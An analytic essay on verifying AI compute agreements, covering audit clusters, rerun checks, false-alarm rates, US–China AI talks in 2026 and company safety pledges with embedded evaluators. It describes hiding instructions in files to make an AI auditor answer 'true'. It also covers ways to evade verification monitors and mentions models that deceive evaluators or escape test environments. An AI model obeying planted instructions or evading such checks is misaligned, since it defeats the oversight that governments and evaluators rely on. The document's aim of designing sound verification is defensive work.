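Cankaya doubts that such coarse information would be enough. A rule against using a permitted model for weapons research concerns the content of the model's replies, and power use reveals almost nothing about that. He would let inspectors read the text inside an audit cluster. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol he cites, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer can leak at most two bits. However, a prover could hide instructions in the files that tell the auditor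 to answer "true". Clio, a similar system, analyses how customers use Claude, and Anthropic has deliberately not connected its findings to automatic enforcement.

### What changes in live use

No compute agreement was under live verification in August 2026, and nothing made public since then appears to have changed that. At the time, Milton was proposing that governments and companies run joint experiments in 2027. The two hardware trials cover few of the conditions an inspector would meet in a rival's data centre.

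| Condition in live use | Closest trial | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed traffic | Lucid: ordinary jobs on 16 chips | Whether reruns can explain the traffic |
| Changing software and hardware | None | Checks that keep working through updates and across chip models |
| Hundreds of thousands of chips | None | Almost everything about installation and upkeep |
| A prover who rehearses on a replica | Lucid: the institute's attackers | An intelligence service's budget and secrecy |
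| A verifier who wants to spy | Lucid: hidden channels, in part | Hostile equipment inside an audit cluster |
| Installation under guard | None; Lucid plans to publish instructions | Guards and engineers from rival states |
| No pause for repairs | None | What happens to the data centre when a monitor fails |

**Traffic and updates.** Lucid's servers will carry a realistic mixture of work, but its monitors don't record the contents, so the trial can't show how much of the traffic a rerun would reproduce. Amodo's taps could show this if they ran on a working cluster. Both trials use the same generation of Nvidia chips, whereas a large operator runs several generations at once and changes its software often. An exact rerun has to match both the chip generation and the software version. Either company's servers could easily host a trial that installs an update halfway through and continues checking.

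Lucid's trial can show whether the monitoring devices work, but it is probably too small to show how the two sides would cope when devices break. Suppose each eight-chip server needs two devices and 1% of devices fail each year. A fleet of 200,000 chips would have 50,000 devices and about 500 failures a year, more than one a day. Lucid's two servers would have four devices and would probably see no failures in 18 months.

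**Repairs.** A company can switch off a test rack while an engineer replaces a part. In a working data centre, the two sides have to decide in advance what happens to a link when its monitor fails. If the link stays open, a one-terabyte model could leave over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. If the link closes automatically, the prover loses customers whenever the verifier's equipment breaks, and a hostile verifier could break its equipment on purpose. A spare monitor on every link would help. It would about double the price, but taps on the outside links are cheap enough to make that affordable.

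A prover can buy or copy the monitoring equipment and rehearse attacks on it in private. If an attack works 1,000 times in a row on the replica, the prover can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. A penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain to deter a single use of such an attack. Repeated use is riskier, because an attack that fails 0.3% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once if it is used every day for a year. To be confident of avoiding this, the prover would have to rehearse the attack far more times than it planned to use it.

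Cankaya adds that the attack would have to be one that public attempts to break the system had missed. Lucid's plan to publish its attackers' findings would make such an attack harder to find. But the institute's experts will report the flaws they find, whereas a government that found one could keep it for later. A replica also lacks any tests the verifier has kept secret or has yet to write.

Most of the attacks on Lucid's list would come from a dishonest owner rather than a spying verifier. Tests for hidden channels would reveal some ways a verifier's device could leak data, but nobody has put a deliberately hostile machine into an audit cluster to see whether the cross-checks stop it. The parts for such a test exist. One team could build the verifier's machine and try to extract a 256-bit key, while another ran the prover's machine and tried to stop them.

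The tap designs still lack an installation procedure. Around 1988 to 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Milton suggests doing the same in British data centres as an inexpensive first step. A mock inspection could show how long it takes to fit taps under guard and what the guards would see. It would not show how a foreign government would behave, which would take an experiment between rivals like the one in 1988.

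### Three false alarms a day

Small error rates matter much more in live use than in a trial. With 3,200 checks a day and an honest mismatch rate of 0.1%, the verifier would get

3,200 × 0.001 = 3.2

false alarms a day, or 1,168 a year. For fewer than one a year, the honest mismatch rate would have to be below one in 1,168,000.

The published tests are far from establishing such a rate. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests, between 41% and 87% of honest replies differed from the rerun in at least one token. A verifier that required identical text would get 1,300 to 2,800 false alarms from 3,200 checks. Exact reruns should do much better. In *ReplayAudit*, all 2,100 training steps matched. But n checks without a mismatch show only, with 95% confidence, that the true mismatch rate is below about 3/n. For 2,100 steps that is 0.14%, which still allows four or five false alarms a day.

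Showing that the rate is below one in 1,168,000 would take about 3.5 million honest reruns without a single mismatch, or three years at 3,200 a day. In a trial, one eight-chip server running at the speeds used in earlier examples could do the reruns in a little over two weeks, not counting the time needed to generate the original replies. This would be a cheap and valuable experiment for a pilot like Amodo's, but the result would hold only for the software tested. If the prover installed an update every week, each version would get only 22,400 checks. Even without a mismatch, those would show only that the new version's rate was probably below one in 7,500.

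False alarms also make cheating harder to detect. Suppose the honest mismatch rate is 0.1% and the prover falsifies another 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks a day, the verifier should then expect 6.4 mismatches instead of 3.2. But the daily count varies so much by chance that, to make fewer than one false accusation a year, the verifier has to wait for a day with ten or more mismatches. The cheating prover has only an 11% chance of reaching ten on any given day. If honest records never produced mismatches, the same checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it each day.

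| | Mismatches expected per day | Chance of ten or more in a day | Mismatches expected in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prover, 0.1% errors | 3.2 | 0.2% | 96 |
| Same errors plus 0.1% cheating | 6.4 | 11% | 192 |
| Errors reduced to zero, 0.1% cheating | 3.2 | 0.2% | 96 |

A verifier can solve part of the problem by adding up its results over time. Over 30 days the first prover would produce about 96 mismatches and the second about 192, a difference far too large to be chance, so the verifier would catch the second prover within weeks.

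It would not catch the third prover, which has made its servers more reliable than expected and uses the agreement's mismatch allowance to cheat. Its mismatches are exactly as frequent as an honest prover's, so counting them can't distinguish the two, however many records are checked. The prover could also have created the allowance by running unreliable software while the two sides were measuring the normal mismatch rate. If an agreement tolerates mismatches in 0.1% of records, its designers therefore have to assume that the prover may cheat on 0.1% of them.

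In Cankaya's reference fleet, 0.1% is 17 million replies a day. If each reply had 600 tokens and the prover could choose every token freely from a vocabulary of 200,000, the replies could carry about 22 gigabytes a day, enough for a one-terabyte model in six or seven weeks. The verifier can reduce this by looking at the size of the mismatches as well as their number. An accident could plausibly explain a reply that differs from the rerun at one token where two choices were nearly tied, but not a reply with 600 unlikely tokens.

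### Malice or malfunction

The verifier still has to find out why a record failed. Engineers call this the attribution problem, and it is hard because a cheat can make cheating look like a fault.

Some faults are easy to identify. If the audit cluster made the mistake, a second rerun will usually match the prover's reply. If the prover recorded the wrong software version or batch size, a rerun with the right one will reproduce the reply exactly, and the prover has a strong reason to search for it. A faulty chip tends to produce many errors, so the verifier can ask for more records from that chip or have someone test it. But if a cosmic ray flipped one bit in the prover's memory, no rerun will reproduce the result, and a prover that altered a single reply could claim that this is what happened.

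Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before they rely on it, so that they know the usual false alarms and their causes. They would then agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage and always ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. He cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. But he leaves the investigation out of his design because it is partly political. The example of the flipped bit also suggests that some cases would never reach a finding.

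Baker and colleagues' steps range from a request for clarification to a temporary halt and partial penalties. They seem easier to carry out because the verifier can respond to a pattern of unexplained mismatches without proving intent. The arrangements for the 1974 test ban went further and allowed one or two slight breaches a year. A fixed allowance avoids disputes, but a government can use it up on purpose. That mattered little for explosions slightly over the 150-kiloton limit, whereas a small breach of a compute agreement could release a stolen or forbidden model.

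Cankaya's rule counts missing plaintext as an outright failure even if a disk broke, so nobody has to establish why it is missing. This seems fair, because the prover can prevent such losses by keeping a second copy, which would cost about another €22.5 million for the 100,000 chips in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate. The same approach would work for wrong software versions and batch sizes, which a careful prover can record correctly. It would be harsh for random bit flips, which even a careful prover can't rule out, so the two sides would still need a small allowance for them.

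False alarms also help a verifier that wants to spy, because each further stage of an investigation reveals more of the prover's data. Three false alarms a day would give it more than a thousand reasons a year to ask for additional records. A temporary halt is even more dangerous, because it lets one government stop its rival's data centre. If the verifier's machine could cause mismatches that looked like the prover's fault, the verifier could trigger a halt itself. The prover would therefore want a limit on how much an investigation may reveal, and would want both its own machine and the third party's to confirm a mismatch before it counted. But the prover could then block a true accusation by having its machine withhold confirmation. If any two of the three machines could establish a mismatch, neither rival could decide alone, provided both governments can find a third party they trust.

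## The United States–China talks of 2026

The United States and China are the governments that would most need such a third party. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government appears to have announced a limit on compute or a way to check the other's promises.

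### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The first agreement listed in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". A few days later the Chinese government confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. Washington had still made no equivalent statement when the Asia Society, an American institute, published its briefing on the coming talks, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

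American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society briefing attributes this mainly to the talks being run by generalist diplomats and security officials, who had neither technical expertise in advanced models nor authority over them.

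Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Afterwards the White House announced a channel for alerts about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi agreed to use the term too. In the more general Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump*).

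Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, leads the trade negotiations that produced the dialogue. He wants a channel for each government to alert the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

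An alert channel can be useful without verification. Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally break into a Chinese bank. Beijing may take the break-in for an attack if Washington stays silent, so Washington has a reason to report it honestly. Washington has much less reason to report an accident that nobody abroad would notice, and Beijing would not learn from the channel that an accident had gone unreported. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more developed channel, modelled on the two countries' military talks about encounters at sea. It would include technical officials and company representatives. After each incident, the two sides would consult and hold a review, which would at least let the side that received a warning ask questions.

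On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

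No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the American government hasn't explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, and nobody has published any rules or a method of checking compliance.

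Even a precise version would be hard to verify. If an officer had to approve every target, a signed log could show that someone pressed a button, but not whether they had thought about the decision. An officer who approves 500 targets in an eight-hour shift spends less than a minute on each. The methods for checking compute don't help, because they only show which computation ran. Either government could also remove the approval step once a war had started, when no inspector would be present.

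### From a promise to a checkable claim

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. It examines how governments can turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three approaches as complementary. The methods vary in maturity, and the paper does not present any of them as ready. It calls for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies before the two countries can find arrangements that both accept.

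Both governments expressed worry about terrorists in May, but an inspector could not measure compliance with a promise to "keep AI away from terrorists". A narrower promise would be that companies test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for its ability to help with biological weapons. An inspector could check a company's claim that a model refused at least 990 of 1,000 agreed prompts and that the model it serves to customers has the same hash as the tested model.

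For that claim, oversight could mean auditors who watch the test and question the staff, proof could mean cryptographic evidence that the tested model wrote the replies, and infrastructure could mean taps or chips that record which model is running. An auditor might hear about a second, unlisted model, which no proof about the first would reveal, but a proof would not depend on staff telling the truth.

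But the final claim covers much less than the original goal. A terrorist could use a smaller model, or download one and remove its safeguards. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that a developer has little control over a model once others have downloaded it.

A compute threshold also goes out of date. Suppose the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves each year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would produce what once took 10^26. To keep covering such models, the two governments would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level. A forbidden run would then need about 3,750 chips for three months instead of 30,000, and a site of about 5 megawatts instead of 42. Hidden data centres would be much harder to find, and the two sides would have to renegotiate how much checking is enough.

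### Whether better verification makes agreement harder

The War on the Rocks essay that recalls the test-ban talks of 1963 gives a reason to expect those negotiations to go badly. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement between the United States and China that is very close to the opening example. He argues that the problems of verifying it would feed one another:

1. A government fears that monitoring will reveal more than whether it keeps the rules, so it restricts the data it provides.
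2. With less data, the other side is less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because AI tools that find more violations can also infer more secrets from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory starts experiments, and a pattern of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. The inspected government also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

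Designs that reveal only a verdict weaken the first step of this argument. If 0.1% of records are false, an audit cluster that checks 3,000 records instead of 300 raises its chance of finding at least one false record from 26% to 95%. It can still release only one combined verdict a day. So for declared workloads, the verifier can become much more certain that the records are accurate without learning much more about their contents.

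The information around the verdict is harder to keep secret. Cankaya's taps produce one hash for each group of packets, so the number of hashes per hour would show how busy a data centre was, and a gap would show an outage. Daley worries about this kind of pattern. The prover could probably hide it by sending dummy packets in quiet periods, generated from an agreed seed so that they could not carry messages. Someone would still have to test how much the pattern revealed with the dummy packets included.

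A verdict without the underlying records may also fail to persuade the people who matter in the third step. An American senator who suspects that China has rigged the audit cluster will want to see those records, which the cluster exists to keep secret. As Daley says of zero-knowledge proofs, a protocol can limit what it reveals but can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

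Verdicts are even less useful for finding undeclared data centres. A verifier needs chip inventories, locations and sometimes visits to find them, and all of these help a spy. The argument therefore seems strongest for subgoal 2B and fairly weak for checks on declared work.

Daley hopes to slow the cycle rather than end it. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but he concedes that this is far from showing that a whole regime could withstand a state.

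He also wants independent tests of the ways critics say a government could cheat. The tests would have agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and published margins of error, and a panel with security clearance could handle the sensitive parts. Opponents of a nuclear test ban used to argue that a cheat could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of an AI agreement could make a similar argument about spreading a secret training run over hundreds of small sites, and researchers could measure now how much this would slow a developer down.

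### Who would inspect

The dialogue has not settled who would carry out inspections, and each of the main options gives someone a different kind of power.

| Arrangement | Who employs the inspectors | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Each government inspects the other | Each side trusts its own findings | Inspectors may spy, and nobody neutral settles disputes |
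| Joint secretariat | Both governments together | Both sides work from the same evidence | Either side may be able to block a finding |
| International agency | An independent body | Can break a tie and admit other countries | Its staff could learn both sides' secrets |

Daley proposes a jointly governed secretariat that would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. National laws would oblige companies and cloud providers to keep the records. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until developers could proceed safely. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties don't trust each other.

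An independent agency could supply the third machine in Cankaya's audit cluster. Under a two-out-of-three rule, that machine would decide the result whenever the two governments' machines disagreed, so both governments would care a great deal about who ran it.

Guards could be a bigger staffing problem than inspectors. Shavit's scheme needed 232 inspectors for the whole world. Staffing one guard post day and night takes about five people, so four posts at each of 50 data centres would need 1,000 guards. If a rival government employed them, each side would have to admit hundreds of foreign guards.

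Neither country yet has a domestic inspector that an agreement could build on. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but Zhao explains that no outside evaluator has a continuing right of access while a company is training a model. China's latest safety framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or escape test environments, but it is only guidance.

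The most experienced evaluator in the United States is CAISI, the NIST centre that works with OpenMined. Its agreements with companies are voluntary, and it has been politically weak. The White House removed a new director in April 2026 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations for a time. The Asia Society briefing describes a general "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who understand the models well enough to evaluate them are not the people with power.

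An American executive order of June 2026 shows how this could limit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants. It encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, so that security agencies can test how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. The test is classified, so American officials could hardly share it with Chinese officials. The Asia Society briefing suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread. It predicts that one to two years of work will produce a mix of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, and that a single treaty is unlikely.

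An agreement would also have to specify whether it covered military data centres. If it exempted them, a government could move a forbidden run onto a base. Limiting exempt chips would reduce the problem. With 5,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months instead of three. The limit would have to apply to all exempt sites combined, and inspectors would still have to count the chips, but would not need to know what they were used for. Military demand is likely to push any limit upwards. On 30 September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for a new command for autonomous warfare (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

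Daley expects the system to depend on countries besides the United States and China that host chips and cloud services, because a company can rent computing power abroad. Taiwan is a particular difficulty because a chip registry would have to start at TSMC's factories, and Beijing does not recognise the Taiwanese government.

Some of these countries want a larger role. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies from Trump in December 2026, and hopes to agree an AI safety pact at the group's summit in Manchester a year later. Few people know what the pact would contain. Burnham will need American and Chinese consent and will probably begin with private talks, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

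### Export controls and joint research

Engineers from both countries would first have to test the equipment together, whatever institution the governments chose. Shih and colleagues list research that both sides can trust as one of the subjects that need attention. American export controls hinder much of this work.

Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An exact rerun depends on the chip model, so a Chinese team that cannot obtain or rent the newest American chips cannot check whether the method works on them.

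Export controls can also apply to models. In 2026 the American government used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because foreign opponents might bypass its safeguards. While such an order applies, Chinese researchers cannot help test a verification method on that model, even if they work in an American laboratory.

Some useful work remains possible. Amodo's test rack uses H200 chips, so a Chinese laboratory with a licence could in principle build a copy and attack it. Cankaya's program runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. He tested it with Qwen3-4B, a freely available Chinese model. Engineers from both countries could also test optical splitters, which contain no chips.

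The Americans would also need access to Chinese technology. As China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own, a verifier will have to reproduce how Chinese chips round numbers, but Cankaya's reruns used Nvidia chips. Chinese officials are also unlikely to accept American chips as neutral test equipment after the dispute over alleged back doors in the H20.

### The American case against limits

American officials justify these restrictions with an argument that also counts against any limit on AI development. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based cyberattacks. In his view the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

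Trump's other objection is economic. He told Fox News that he could accept reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

The argument about staying ahead is fairly strong against a cap on training. Suppose American companies can train models with 10^27 FLOP and Chinese companies with 3 × 10^26. A cap of 10^26 would remove the American advantage even if both sides kept to it. Limits appeal more to the country that is behind, which may be part of why Xi has been more willing to call for safeguards.

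A duty to declare large runs is easier to defend, because the leader could train as much as before. The leader would give up some secrecy, but its rival would have to declare large runs too. Daley thinks even this exchange is attractive only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If Trump means literally that whoever wins AI wins everything, warning a rival is a serious disadvantage.

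Chinese officials and commentators are suspicious for their own reasons. When a reporter asked in September about American executives' calls to slow AI development, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao points out that the best-known of these proposals also included blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing was bound to consider how the proposal would affect the race. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

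Trump has not ruled out all cooperation. In November he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate rules for safety. The measures agreed so far are an alert channel, an exchange of testing methods and a general promise about military decisions. They fit this position because they leave both countries free to train whatever they like, and they also require no inspectors.

### Which has to come first

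Amodo, which develops verification tools and so has a stake in the question, argues that such tools would let the two countries slow down together without naive trust. On this view, governments can't seriously consider a limit until they know they could check it. The main reason to doubt that the tools would be enough is Daley's point that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Without that interest, governments have little reason to pay for a system or to let a rival test one in their buildings. Milton puts the most anyone could have spent on the technology at £15 million, which suggests that few governments have felt much need for it.

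Nuclear history offers some support to both sides. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This shows that technical work can come first, although the treaty has never entered into force. The American and Soviet governments needed only eight months to arrange their first joint nuclear test once their leaders wanted it.

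Starting work on verification early could let the two governments reach an agreement while they still want one. Suppose a serious AI accident persuades both to accept limits, and their interest lasts for a year. If they began work on verification only then, they would be far too late, since Harack and colleagues estimate that it would take five years. If the equipment already existed, they would mainly have to install it, which Cankaya hopes to do in weeks or months. The lowest cost estimate in the UN brief was tens of millions of dollars, a small loss if no agreement ever follows.

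Engineers can build taps, reruns and memory challenges, and try to defeat them, without an intergovernmental agreement, but both governments would have to permit installing equipment under guard or placing a rival's machine in an audit cluster. Daley suggests starting with parallel national tests or unofficial joint ones, run in short cycles so that researchers can revise them as AI changes. Both governments could allow these tests without accepting any limit. The dialogue would be an obvious place to arrange them, and Washington would probably have to exempt the test equipment from its export controls.

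## Safety pledges between AI companies in 2026

American courts can enforce a contract between two American AI companies, whereas no court can enforce an agreement between the US and Chinese governments. Two companies could therefore agree to limit their training runs, hire an auditor to check both, and set a fine for cheating. No such contract has become public. In 2026 the companies' leaders and staff signed or published several statements about AI safety, but none of these gives one company the right to check another's chips.

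### What the companies put in writing

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter argues that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asks the American government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

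The letter is not binding. Its signatories ask for tools that could slow AI development, but do not promise to slow down or to open their data centres. IFP, an American think tank, calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seemed less sympathetic, saying on the day his chief scientist signed that the rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

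On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". It also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. It made the promise to the public rather than to a rival, so no rival could sue it for backing out.

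OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the full plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A limit on training would restrict the research that Musk expects to continue.

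The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Its main sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" and introduces four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
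- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports

None of these layers limits a company's compute or requires the company to report it to anyone else. Nvidia also signed, but the Accord has no provision for it to track its chips.

### The Accord under the foreign-investment test

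The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments for security risks and can allow a deal on condition that the companies sign an agreement to reduce the risk. Such agreements must legally be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to a former official in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official finds that the Accord leaves it to others to create these conditions.

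The official objects that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing more capable systems. That is true, but good internal controls could still prevent some accidents while the companies compete.

The Accord is hard to verify because its signatories state only what they believe companies should do, so a company that does nothing has not clearly broken that statement. The official says any government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should". The requirement for an outside auditor helps a little, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text establishes no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

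Monitoring stays mostly inside each company, because the auditor's reports go to a committee of that company's board. The Accord does not require a company to share these reports with the government or its competitors. The companies promise only that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

Enforcement is the Accord's weakest point. CFIUS can fine a company that breaks its agreement, whereas Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the text also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That commitment might carry some legal weight, since the Federal Trade Commission has often acted against companies that broke published privacy promises, but a promise this general would be hard to prosecute.

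The signatories' best argument for voluntary controls is that companies can adopt them faster than governments can pass laws. Amodei writes that passing laws can take time, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Accord allows for laws later, once the technology has developed further. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step".

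Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, other companies take much more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly to get the job.

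Events that autumn gave the voluntary approach some support. Anthropic had evaluators working within five weeks of its pledge, and OpenAI had signed up its own within about nine. Congress could not be expected to pass a law that quickly.

### What the evaluators can see

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

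Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to do so. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

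OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Depending on the task, they can use saved versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine their developers' control. Its work is subject to "scoped rules of access", but Apollo may publicly explain the limits on that work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

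Critics told NPR that the arrangement was much narrower than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

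Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the Accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. This seems right because the Accord calls only for an independent evaluator, and a company can satisfy it while giving that evaluator much less freedom than an employee has.

### How this differs from checking a rival's compute

An embedded evaluator learns a great deal about one company. Under a compute protocol, rival companies would learn very little about each other, but each would have to be able to determine whether the other was keeping a specific promise.

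| | Embedded evaluator | Compute protocol between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An outside group chosen by the company | The rivals, or a verifier that they both accept |
| What the checker sees | Staff, documents and internal systems, within agreed limits | Commitments to records, and verdicts on a random sample |
| Who is told | The company, then the public through edited reports | Every party to the agreement |
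| What follows a breach | Criticism, unless the company, a court or a regulator acts | The penalty set in the contract |

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

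But METR now works with two rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to spend no more than 20% of their chip time on automated AI research, METR could examine the job records at both companies and tell each only whether the other had kept its promise. This would need new contracts, because the METR team at Anthropic is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR would also need a separate count of the chips, because a company could leave a cluster out of its records. But a large secret cluster would be harder to hide at an AI company than on a military base, because engineers often move between AI companies.

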